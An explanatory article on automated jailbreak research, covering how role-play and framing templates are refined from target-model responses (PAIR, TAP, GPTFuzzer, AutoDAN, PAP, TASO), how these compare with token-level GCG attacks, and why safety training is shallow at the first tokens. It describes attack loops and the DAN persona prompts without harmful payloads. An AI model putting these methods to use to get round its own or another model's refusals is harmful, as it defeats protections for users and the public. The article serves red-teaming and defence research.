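# Semantic template optimisation: how role-play and framing jailbreaks are refined, why they steer a whole response, and how they compare with token-level attacks

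## What is a jailbreak template?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request that its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. A jailbreak template is readable text, such as a role, a fictional scene or a stated purpose, that someone places around the request to get the model to answer. People wrote the first templates by hand in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers have automated the work through template optimisation, in which a program rewrites a template, submits it to the model under attack (the target model) and uses the response to guide the next revision. Safety researchers use these methods to find weaknesses in models, but the methods also work for people who want to misuse them.

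A token-level attack is another kind of jailbreak, in which a program searches for a string of word fragments and symbols, readable or not, that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Much of the research compares templates with token-level attacks. To follow the comparisons, a reader needs some idea of how a model produces text and what an attacker can observe.

### How a model writes and why it refuses

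A language model works on tokens. A token is a unit of text: a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which typically runs to tens of thousands, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *AutoDAN*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. For a prompt of *n* tokens and a response of *L* tokens, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the probability of the whole response as a product:

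$$q(x_{n+1:n+L}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{L} q(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The probability of each token in a response depends on the whole prompt and the response so far. A template therefore affects the fiftieth token of an answer as well as the first, and each token the model produces affects those that follow.

The model also has no separate channel for instructions. It receives the developer's standing directions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the user has wrapped around that request as one run of text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many security flaws in applications that use language models to this.

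Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model only to predict the next token of text, most of it from the internet. Developers then train it further on examples of ideal answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows: people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. These later stages also teach the model to give high probability to a refusal when a request falls in a class the developer has ruled out. Because the training shifts probabilities rather than adding a fixed rule, and those probabilities depend on the whole input, the words around a request can make a refusal less likely.

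Many services add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic, for instance, runs safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, alongside its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, which covers attacks on either the model or these outside safeguards. "Direct" means that the attacker is the user, rather than someone who hides instructions in a document that the model will process for another person. Research on template optimisation mostly uses "jailbreak" in a narrower sense, for attacks that try to overcome the model's own refusal.

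### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches for a jailbreak depends on what the target model returns. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on testing defences, distinguishes three settings.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the full model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This is normally the case for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would alter the probability of a chosen output. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the token-level attack that most later work uses as its reference point, depends on these gradients. It takes about 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries in total, to find a 20-token string.

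An attacker without access to a model's weights may still receive token probabilities along with the text. According to *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's API returns them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at a time. The attacker can use these probabilities to see that one prompt came much closer to getting an answer than another, even when both drew the same refusal, word for word.

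In the most restrictive setting, which is also that of an ordinary chat window, the attacker sees only the text of the reply. Gradient methods cannot run there directly, but a person or another language model can still interpret the reply and respond to it, and most template methods rely on this.

The settings mix in practice. In *SoK*, a systematisation of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let their black-box attacker search on a substitute model and use the result on the real target, which works only if the jailbreak transfers. They exclude attackers who retrain the target or write the start of its response, because they want to measure failures that arise from the model's own behaviour.

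### A template as a function

A template is a function *T* that turns a request *Q* into a prompt, *P* = *T*(*Q*). Xu and colleagues similarly define a jailbreak as a transformation of a prompt that the model would otherwise refuse.

Suppose the request is a harmless one, such as how long to boil an egg. A template could set it in a radio play, where a listener calls a cookery programme to ask the question and the model has to write the host's reply. The same scene still works if the question is about repotting a fern. The scene is *T*, the question is *Q*, and the model receives the text *T*(*Q*).

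Hand-written templates often have an open slot of this kind and accept any request. Automated methods often write a fresh scene for each request and reword the request inside it, so that what they find is strictly one value, *T*(*Q*), and no general function. (Engineers also use "template" for the fixed formatting that a chat service puts around every message. A jailbreak template sits inside that.)

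The target model *f* then produces a response, *f*(*P*). Because software samples the tokens, the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so success is a probability. A judge *E*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, examines the response and returns 1 if it answers the request and 0 if it does not. Wang and colleagues state the attacker's aim as a search for the prompt that maximises

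$$\Pr\big[E(f(P),\,Q)=1\big]$$

The second argument of *E* is the original request. Xu and colleagues do not show the judge the rewritten prompt, arguing that a transformation may change the wording of a request so much that the prompt can no longer be used to check whether a response matches the original intent. In the radio play, a host who chats about breakfast and never gives a time has followed the prompt without answering the question. Chao and colleagues, by contrast, gave their judge the prompt as well as the response, for context.

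An attack success rate averages these verdicts over either attempts or requests. If a template succeeded on one attempt in ten, and attempts were independent, 30 attempts at a request would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A paper could therefore report 10% or 96% for the same template. Chao and colleagues count by request and allow up to 90 queries for each.

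A reported success rate depends on the judge as much as on how successes are counted. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the language model that followed them, and the reported success rate of one GCG variant went from 6% to 88%. Simpler judges, which look for a stock refusal phrase at the start of the response and count its absence as a success, can mistake a plain warning for a jailbreak. Davis and colleagues propose an indirect test. One model sees only the response and infers the request it would answer, and a further step checks whether that inferred request matches the original better than a set of near-miss decoys. With this test, the gap between judging models on the same attack shrank from 82 points to 12. When the test errs, it tends to miss real jailbreaks rather than count false ones.

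In earlier work, Chao and colleagues faced the same trade-off when choosing an automatic judge. They compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases, but it counted 16% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. They chose Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier that counted 7% of the failures as successes and missed 47% of the genuine jailbreaks. Success rates from that judge are more likely to be too low than too high.

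Research on template optimisation has mostly used a judge's yes-or-no verdict, which also doesn't show how much the model's answer matters. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a newspaper primer of November 2026, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now grades successful jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards by what capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easily others could find and use the method.

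### From "Do Anything Now" to automated search

Users got round ChatGPT's refusals on the day of its release, and *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post from December 2022, collected several of their methods. The best-known jailbreak followed within weeks, when a student who gave only the name Walker posted a prompt on Reddit that cast the chatbot as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona exempt from its maker's rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that some users found within days that the prompt no longer worked. Others changed the wording until it did and posted the results as numbered versions. By February 2023 they had reached DAN 5.0, which added a points game with a penalty for leaving the role. These Reddit users were optimising a template by hand, which programs can now do automatically.

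To measure how far the practice had spread, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, which averaged 555 tokens, 50% longer than ordinary prompts. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. Developers also revised their models, and on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than one time in ten, though light rewording restored much of the most effective one's strength.

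These persona prompts worked against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that generation, but their success rates from that time are poor evidence of how well they would work against a 2026 model. They matter now because of what researchers learned from them. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 participants of varied expertise wrote jailbreak prompts, then presented a prototype that generated such prompts automatically.

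In October 2023, three groups published methods that generate readable jailbreaks automatically. Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model, the attacker model, writes a prompt and revises it after each failure. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), named after the DAN prompts, starts from a hand-written jailbreak and uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and vary it. Zhu and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated method that builds readable text from scratch, one token at a time.

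### Two families and a disputed border

Most authors now sort automated jailbreaks into two families. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls them token-level and prompt-level, while Wang and colleagues call them suffix optimisation and template optimisation. A token-level attack on the egg question would leave the question unchanged and add a token suffix, a run of broken words and punctuation that means nothing to a reader. The attack usually searches for a suffix that makes the response begin with a phrase of agreement. A template method rewrites the prose around the question and is usually guided by a judgement of the whole response.

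The usual measure of the difference in the text itself is perplexity, which is low for fluent prose and high for random strings. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in fifty, the text's perplexity would be 50. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, cites a measurement that nearly 90% of GCG's strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

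Authors disagree about where particular methods belong. The table shows how three recent papers place the same three attacks.

| Method | What the search changes | What guides the search | Wang and colleagues | Pratap and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Single tokens in a suffix | Gradients and the probability of a set opening | Suffix | Token-level | Token-level |
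| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Sentences and word choices in a readable prompt | The probability of a set opening | Template | Token-level | Both levels |
| PAIR | The whole prompt | A judge's verdict on the response | Template | Token-level | Prompt-level |

Only Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with GCG and AutoDAN instead of with semantic jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues designed it as a prompt-level method, and Davis and colleagues also class it as one. Pratap and colleagues argue that all three methods produce statistically odd text with the harmful part packed into a compact stretch, usually a suffix, but the perplexity figure they offer in support covers only GCG. They define a semantic jailbreak as fluent text of ordinary perplexity with no short stretch whose removal would disarm it, and a typical PAIR prompt appears to meet both conditions.

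AutoDAN is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues designed it to produce fluent text that passes a perplexity test, and it edits by swapping sentences between prompts and replacing words with near-synonyms. However, it scores each candidate by the probability that the response will begin with a fixed affirmative phrase, as GCG does, so it needs token probabilities from the target model. It belongs with PAIR if attacks are sorted by their text, but with GCG if they are sorted by the signal they use. Xu and colleagues record it at both levels and place it with GCG in their seven-way grouping by mechanism.

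Here, a method counts as semantic if it searches over readable text. PAIR and the AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues are therefore semantic, since every candidate they try is prose, while GCG is token-level. The AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues is a borderline case. It chooses each next token by a weighted sum of two scores, one for how much the token favours the wanted response and one for how naturally it continues the text so far. The readability score determines the choice where grammar leaves only one plausible token, so the attack has room to choose only where several would fit. The result reads as prose, but the search runs over the vocabulary, so the method counts as token-level, though only just.

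The rule does not cover what access an attack needs. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN is semantic, but someone with only a chat window cannot use it unless they run it on an open model and hope the prompt transfers.

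## How is a template refined from a model's responses?

Every method that refines templates automatically needs a way to propose templates, a target model to try them on, a judge that scores the responses, and a rule for choosing which templates to keep and revise further. The Reddit users who revised DAN proposed, judged and chose templates themselves, with ChatGPT as the target model. Automated methods use programs, many of them language models, for these steps.

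In symbols, the method records attempt *t* as a template *T*, a response *R* and a score *S*, and an update rule *U* turns the record into the next template:

$$R_t=f(T_t(Q)),\qquad S_t=E(R_t,Q),\qquad T_{t+1}=U\big((T_1,R_1,S_1),\dots,(T_t,R_t,S_t)\big)$$

Methods differ mainly in how much of this record they use to update the template. Some use only the scores, some pass the full text of each response to another model, and one well-known method uses none of the record.

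### Two rounds of a harmless search

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is instructed not to reveal how any novel ends, and a tester wants to check whether it follows this rule. The request *Q* is for the ending of one particular novel. In the first round, the tester's program places the request inside a reading-group discussion. The chatbot joins in and talks about the characters, but not the last chapter. A judge that compares the reply with *Q* might score it 3 out of 10, because the reply is about the right book but doesn't give the ending.

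In the second round, the program keeps the reading group, which the chatbot accepted, and changes the part that failed. The first scene didn't show whether the readers had finished the book, so the chatbot reasonably held back. In the new scene, the readers have finished it and are discussing the last chapter. The chatbot now describes the book's closing scene, the judge scores the reply 10, and the search stops.

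The second change depended on the text of the first reply. From a score of 3 alone, the program could tell that the reading group did better than a scene that scored 1, but not what to fix. The search could also go wrong because of the program or the judge. The program might drift into asking how the novel begins and get a full but useless answer. Or the chatbot might invent an ending, which a judge that did not know the book would count as a success.

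### Changing a pool of templates

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes its loop from fuzzing, a way of testing software that feeds a program altered inputs and keeps the ones that make it crash or behave in a new way. Its pool began with 77 hand-written templates, each with an open slot for the question. On each turn, GPTFUZZER picks a template, has a language model alter it, fills the slot, queries the target model and judges the reply. It adds successful templates to the pool, where they can be picked again, and discards the rest.

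A template can be altered in five ways, by writing a new scene in the same style, merging it with another template, adding material at the start, shortening it, or rephrasing it. Yu and colleagues reran the search against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat with only one kind of alteration at a time, and each did worse than all five together. Merging alone came closest, with its best template working on 47% of the questions, compared with 60% for the best template from the full set.

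To choose which template to alter, the program has to weigh templates that have worked against templates it has hardly tried. One standard rule gives each template the score

$$\text{score}=\bar r+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* the number of times the program has picked it, *N* the number of turns and *c* a constant. Take *c* = 1 after 100 turns. A template with an average reward of 0.4 that the program has picked 20 times scores about 1.06, while one with an average of 0.1 that it has picked once scores about 2.25, so the neglected template goes next. As its count rises, its bonus shrinks and its record decides.

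A fuzzing loop calls its judge on every turn, so the judge has to be fast. Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier on responses they had labelled by hand. It judged 1,540 responses in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took 87 minutes, and it agreed with the human labels more often. To find templates that work on many questions, the program tested each new template on 100 questions and kept it if it succeeded on even one. Each template therefore used 100 queries, so a budget of 50,000 queries was enough to test 500 templates.

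The search depended heavily on its starting templates. Yu and colleagues tried 77 hand-written templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 questions. Forty-seven of the templates worked on none of the questions, and 46 of the questions resisted every template. Starting from the five best templates, the program found a working variant for all 46 questions, with an average of about 22 queries each. Starting only from the 47 failed templates, it still found one for 21 questions, but it needed far more queries. Templates that no longer work can therefore be useful starting points, so a model that blocks a published list of jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to variants of them.

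AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm of Liu and colleagues, also keeps a population of prompts, but it scores them by how likely the model is to begin its response with a set opening instead of using a judge. A language model writes the first population. In each generation the program keeps the best prompts unchanged, recombines parts of others and varies their wording. The search stops when the response contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals, or when it reaches the maximum number of generations.

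*CRaFT* (2026), which uses AutoDAN as a baseline, gives typical settings of 100 generations of 16 prompts, with a tenth of the population carried over each time. At these settings, AutoDAN scores at most about 1,600 prompts per request, a small fraction of what GCG needs. *CRaFT* calls AutoDAN "gray-box", while Xu and colleagues list it as requiring full access to the model.

### Giving the replies to an attacker model

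In PAIR, Chao and colleagues replace the fixed set of alterations with an attacker model that revises its prompts using feedback. After a failed attempt, PAIR adds the prompt, the response and the judge's verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes a new prompt with a short assessment of the last one. The attacker model can see all its previous attempts, but the target model receives each prompt in a fresh conversation, so earlier attempts cannot affect its response.

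Chao and colleagues gave the attacker model one of three sets of standing directions, based on role-play, logical appeal or the endorsement of an authority. Role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 requests on which PAIR succeeded against Vicuna-13B, an open model. When they removed the worked examples from the directions, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the written assessments instead lowered it only to 87%, though the attacker model could still read the replies in that version.

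PAIR usually revises each prompt at most twice. It runs 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, because Chao and colleagues found that success was most likely on the first or second attempt and that further attempts added less and less. Its gain over a static template may therefore come as much from the variety of its first drafts as from feedback.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues built their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), on PAIR's conversation and added ways to control the variety. As Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, describe it, each round has four steps:

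1. The attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt, four in their experiments.
2. An evaluator model removes revisions that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request.
3. The program sends the rest to the target model, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no response reaches 10, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

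PAIR is the special case of this method with one revision per prompt and no removals. Mehrotra and colleagues tested each addition by leaving it out in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests and used 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times for each request to make up for its smaller size. Without the removal of off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and used 55.4 queries on average.

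Mehrotra and colleagues explain that removing off-topic candidates raises the success rate because only ten prompts survive each round, and off-topic prompts can otherwise take all ten places. In the bookshop case, a few questions about the novel's opening could displace every question about its ending. The removal step needs no queries to the target model, but it does need an evaluator call for every candidate, which the published query counts leave out.

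### Persuasion, libraries and principles

The attacker model in PAIR and TAP starts each request with only its standing instructions. Other designs give it named strategies. The simplest of these, persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), uses no feedback. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) introduced PAP along with a taxonomy of persuasion techniques drawn from decades of social science research. A language model rewrites the request once for each technique, and the program sends the results to the target model.

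The taxonomy has 40 techniques, though later work usually runs only the strongest few. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used the top five on 200 requests to produce 1,000 prompts. None of those prompts depended on how the target model had responded to another, so by the definition used here, PAP generates templates without optimising them. It is a useful comparison because if a loop does no better than PAP, its feedback has not helped. PAIR does use feedback, and Chao and colleagues took its three sets of directions from the taxonomy.

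*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds its own library of strategies and, despite its name, is not a genetic algorithm. It defines a strategy as any text that raises the score when added. The program first runs a loop much like PAIR's, without any strategies, and logs every prompt, response and score. It then draws pairs of attempts from the log. When one attempt scored higher than the other, a summarising model compares the two prompts, names the difference and writes a short definition, which goes into the library.

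The program files each entry under the response that came before the improvement. When the target model later gives a similar response, the program finds the entries whose responses are closest in meaning and picks those that brought the largest gains. If the best strategy raised the score by more than five points, the attacker model gets that strategy alone. If the gains were between two and five points, it gets several strategies and may combine them. If the gains were smaller, the program tells it to avoid those strategies and try something new. For the bookshop chatbot, if a reply discusses the characters but omits the ending, the program would retrieve strategies that worked after similar replies, perhaps about a different novel.

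Liu, Li and colleagues report that once the library exists, a successful request takes 6.7 queries on average, against about 52 for both PAIR and TAP. That figure excludes the queries used to build the library. After a first stage on 50 requests, the program went through a set of 400 requests five times with up to 150 attempts at each, which allows as many as 300,000 queries, although most searches would have stopped early. The rival methods were given the same total number of attempts. The final test used the same 400 requests, but the success rate fell by less than four points on requests from other datasets, so the library's success was not limited to the requests used to build it.

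*CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) avoids the library by having people write the strategies. The name stands for "composition of principles", and each principle is a short description of one kind of change, such as expanding the text or altering its style. For each request, an attacker model chooses several principles and applies them together. Expansion was the most common choice among successful attempts, at 12%, followed by expansion combined with an inserted phrase, at 9.8%.

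CoP scores each new prompt on how fully the response answers the original request and how closely the prompt still resembles that request. A new prompt replaces the current best only if its first score is higher. If the second score falls below a threshold, the program starts over, because even a refined prompt is useless if it asks the wrong question.

AutoDAN-Turbo has to build a strategy library once, but its results suggest that rebuilding the library for each new target model is optional, contrary to a criticism by Xiong and colleagues. Liu, Li and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies against Llama-2-7B and used it unchanged on other models. With one attacker model, it succeeded on 50.6% of requests against Llama-3-8B, and further learning on that target added only about four points.

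### What the queries cost

The table compares the designs. The last column gives the number of queries to the target model per request, unless noted otherwise.

| Method | What the search varies | What comes back | Queries to the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | A pool of general templates | Success or failure | Up to 500, or 50,000 for a template that serves 100 questions |
| AutoDAN | A population of prompts | The probability of a set opening | Up to about 1,600 scorings |
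| PAIR | One prompt per conversation | The full response and a verdict | Up to 90; 10 to 56 per success |
| TAP | A tree of prompts | The full response and a score out of 10 | 12 to 116 on average, depending on the model |
| PAP | The persuasion technique | Nothing | One per technique, often five |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | The choice and mix of learned strategies | The full response, a score and similar past cases | 6.7 per success, after building the library |
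| CoP | The mix of human-written principles | Two scores | Up to 17 times fewer than rival methods |

These counts are only roughly comparable. Mehrotra and colleagues measured an average of 47 queries for PAIR against the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and Liu, Li and colleagues measured 28 against the same version. The two teams used different requests and judges, and Liu, Li and colleagues counted only successful searches. A method can also have a low average because it fails on the hard requests, which leaves only the easier ones in the count.

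The number of queries to the target model matters most to someone who pays for each one or who might lose access. Yu and colleagues note that a service may block an account that sends too many. For a developer testing its own model, running the attacker and judge models may cost more than running the target. Chao and colleagues report that a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna takes about half a minute and costs under three US cents in total, while GCG takes nearly two hours on a specialised processor.

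### Scores and descriptions

A description of how an attempt failed is more useful than a score alone, because failures with the same score can need different repairs. For example, the bookshop chatbot might refuse outright, or it might agree but give the ending of another novel. A judge would give both replies 1 out of 10, but the refusal calls for a different setting, while the wrong ending calls for a clearer question in the same setting.

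PAIR and TAP return the full response, so the attacker model can work out such a diagnosis, but it does this from one response at a time. Wang and colleagues make the diagnosis a step of its own in TASO, which alternates between optimising a template and optimising a token suffix. After a failed attempt, the template half of the loop runs as follows:

1. The program samples several responses to the same prompt, five by default.
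2. An attacker model reads them together and summarises the distinct ways in which they failed.
3. The same model turns each kind of failure into a constraint, a direction that rules it out.
4. The program adds the constraints to a running list and writes the list into the next template.

Sampling several responses shows the range of what the model does with a prompt. With the bookshop chatbot, five samples might include two polite refusals, two discussions that stop before the last chapter and one summary of the wrong book. The next template would then include a constraint against each. A rare failure might never have appeared in PAIR's single attempts.

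Wang and colleagues reason that an attacker cannot easily say in advance what a good response will look like, but can observe the bad ones. They assume that the failures fall into separate kinds, *b₁* to *bₘ*, so that the chance of failure is a sum:

$$\Pr[E(f(P),Q)=0]=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Pr[b_j]$$

A constraint that makes one kind of failure rarer lowers the sum, unless the responses fail in another way instead, as they sometimes will. For example, a chatbot told not to discuss themes may refuse, which is a reason to repeat the loop and keep the earlier constraints. By default, TASO updates the list of constraints up to ten times, so a template can end up with 50 of them.

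The number of queries TASO's full loop uses varies widely between models. Wang and colleagues report about 205 per request for GPT-4 Turbo, 6 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and more than 21,000 for Llama-3-70B. These totals overstate the queries needed to refine the descriptions because they include the suffix search, which tests many strings for each template, while each template update adds only a handful of responses. Measuring how much the descriptions contribute requires separating them from the suffix, as Wang and colleagues do in their ablations.

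AutoDAN-Turbo gets some of the same benefit without labelling the failure. It looks up strategies by the response that preceded them, so two failures with equal scores can lead to different strategies. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN use scores to decide which templates survive, but they alter templates the same way whatever the target model wrote.

### Why loops stall

Feedback does not always lead to better prompts. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR performed worse when they let a conversation run past 50 attempts, because the attacker model kept generating the same thing. The model writes each prompt with its earlier prompts in context and tends to continue the patterns in that context, so a long record of similar failures can make another similar attempt more likely.

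A search can also settle on a local optimum, a template that beats every small variation of itself but is far from the best available. The scoring rule that Yu and colleagues first considered tends to cause this. Once a template succeeds, the rule selects it and its descendants more often and other families of templates less often. They replaced the rule with one that arranges templates in a tree, with each new template placed under the one it came from. The program sometimes stops partway down a branch to alter an older template, and it reduces the reward for successes at the end of long branches. The change raised the best template's success rate from 55% to 60%, compared with 37% when templates were picked at random.

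Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GuardVal*, treat stagnation as something to measure. Their method sets one language model to attack another, with the attacking model taking several roles in turn: it writes a question that tests a safety guideline, wraps it in a scenario, evaluates the response and suggests improvements. They observed that with direct feedback alone the scenarios became repetitive and kept pressing on the same weakness. They therefore added an optimiser, which tracks how much the attacking model's text changes from round to round:

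$$g_t=\lVert R'_t-R'_{t-1}\rVert,\qquad m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Here *R′* is the attacking model's output, *g* is the size of the latest change, and *m* and *v* are running averages of the changes and of their squares. *β₁* and *β₂* set how quickly the influence of earlier rounds fades. The formulas come from Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. When the recent average moves outside its normal range, the optimiser rewrites the verbal feedback to prompt larger changes if the scenarios have stopped changing, or steadier changes if they are changing erratically.

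The evidence that the optimiser helps is a single case, though a telling one. Without it, Google's Gemini repeatedly failed to jailbreak itself within ten rounds, and with it, Gemini succeeded. In the misinformation tests, which used the full method, Gemini needed 1.7 rounds on average against itself. However, *g* measures how much the text changes, not whether it improves, so a loop that swaps one useless scene for a completely different useless scene would appear to be working.

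*GuardVal* also complicates the finding from PAIR that most successes come early. Most of the eight models in its tests withstood the first round, and jailbreaks usually took an average of two to five rounds, though a few pairs took more than ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test that stops after one round would make every model look strong. The two results can be reconciled because PAIR gets 30 first attempts at each request, which can have the same effect as revising one attempt over several rounds.

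Some refinement loops stop because one of the models refuses its task. In *GuardVal*, Llama-2-7B sometimes refused to act as the evaluator, and the run had to restart with a new prompt. Xiong and colleagues found that their attacker model refused to work on 16 of 400 requests. Refusals may also explain why GPT-3.5 did worse as PAIR's attacker model than two open models, one of them much smaller. Chao and colleagues suggest that its safety training interfered and that it had trouble with the output format.

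A search can stop finding new kinds of template even when it runs smoothly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions and structures with the hand-written ones it starts from, and that it has difficulty finding a new kind of attack. To test whether outside ideas help, Liu, Li and colleagues waited until AutoDAN-Turbo had gone 3,000 attempts without finding a new strategy, then added seven that other researchers had devised. In a run against Llama-2-7B, its library grew from 73 strategies to 86, an increase larger than the seven added, and the success rate rose by about four percentage points. Adding the same seven at the beginning helped less, because there were no other strategies yet to combine them with.

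### How developers use the loops

A developer can run the same loop on its own model before release. *GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *GuardVal*, starts from the rules that a model is supposed to follow. Government guidelines on AI tend to be general. The European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, for example, call for developers to respect fundamental rights but don't specify prompts for checking this in a chatbot.

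GUARD turns such a guideline into test questions by assigning roles to language models. One extracts the principles in the text, another finds situations in which they might conflict, and a third drafts questions. A reviewer scores each draft for harmfulness, similarity to established test questions and fit with the guideline, and sends weak ones back with comments. GUARD refines the questions this way before giving any to the target model.

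If the target model answers a question it should refuse, GUARD records a violation. If it refuses, a second stage looks for a scene in which it would answer. Jin and colleagues split 78 published jailbreaks into fragments and grouped them by function, because developers soon block a published prompt as a whole, but its parts may still work. A generator builds a scene from sampled fragments, an evaluator compares the new response with the model's earlier refusal, and an optimiser suggests changes. The loop stops when the response is sufficiently unlike the refusal. The developer then receives a report of which guidelines the model upheld and in which scenes it failed.

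The stopping rule is weak because a response can be very unlike a refusal and still not answer the question, as when the bookshop chatbot gives the ending of the wrong novel. A developer would need to check the report, by hand or with a judge that compares each response with the original question, before treating every entry as a real failure.

Developers can also train models on the jailbreaks these loops find. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that automated jailbreaks could replace some of those that human experts write for safety training. Yu and colleagues are more doubtful about training against each template as it appears. They cite a template that worked on an early version of GPT-3.5 but failed on its successor, which OpenAI had trained to refuse more reliably. Adding new text at the start of the template made it work on both versions.

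## Why do the first words of a response matter so much?

Developers can train a model to refuse many jailbreak templates and still leave it vulnerable to new ones, partly because safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and measured it in two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

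On 330 harmful requests from a standard test set, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with a single refusal phrase 96.7% of the time.

### Measuring the gap token by token

Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version, the pre-trained model it was made from. For each of the 330 requests, they obtained a full harmful answer from a copy of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards had been removed in earlier work. At every position in that answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the next token.

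The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position *k* it is

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* with the subscript is the answer so far, and *v* runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero at any position where the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the only possible first words were "Sorry" and "The", and the safety-trained model gave "Sorry" a probability of 95% while the base model gave it 10%. The divergence at the first word would then be about 2.

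In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next word much as its base version did, and a base model continues the text it is given.

Qi and colleagues then tested the reverse by starting the base models' responses with a refusal. The most effective refusal phrase, only a few words long, reduced the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base version of Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These base models had no safety training, but in the text they learned from, someone who opens with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to help. A model can therefore pass a safety test even if training has only taught it to begin its responses with a refusal.

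### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first token alone. If that token has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole answer can be no more likely than that, even if the model is certain to complete the answer once it has produced the first token. If so, anything that raises the first token's probability to one half also raises the whole answer's probability to one half.

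Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers for training don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse mid-sentence. Reinforcement learning scores the responses the model itself produces, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the same effect mathematically. Given a long enough opening, a base model already continues it consistently. The paper proves that, under this condition, two common training methods make only weak corrections at late positions. Because the first update leaves the model close to the base model at those positions, the second update is weak there too, and so on through training.

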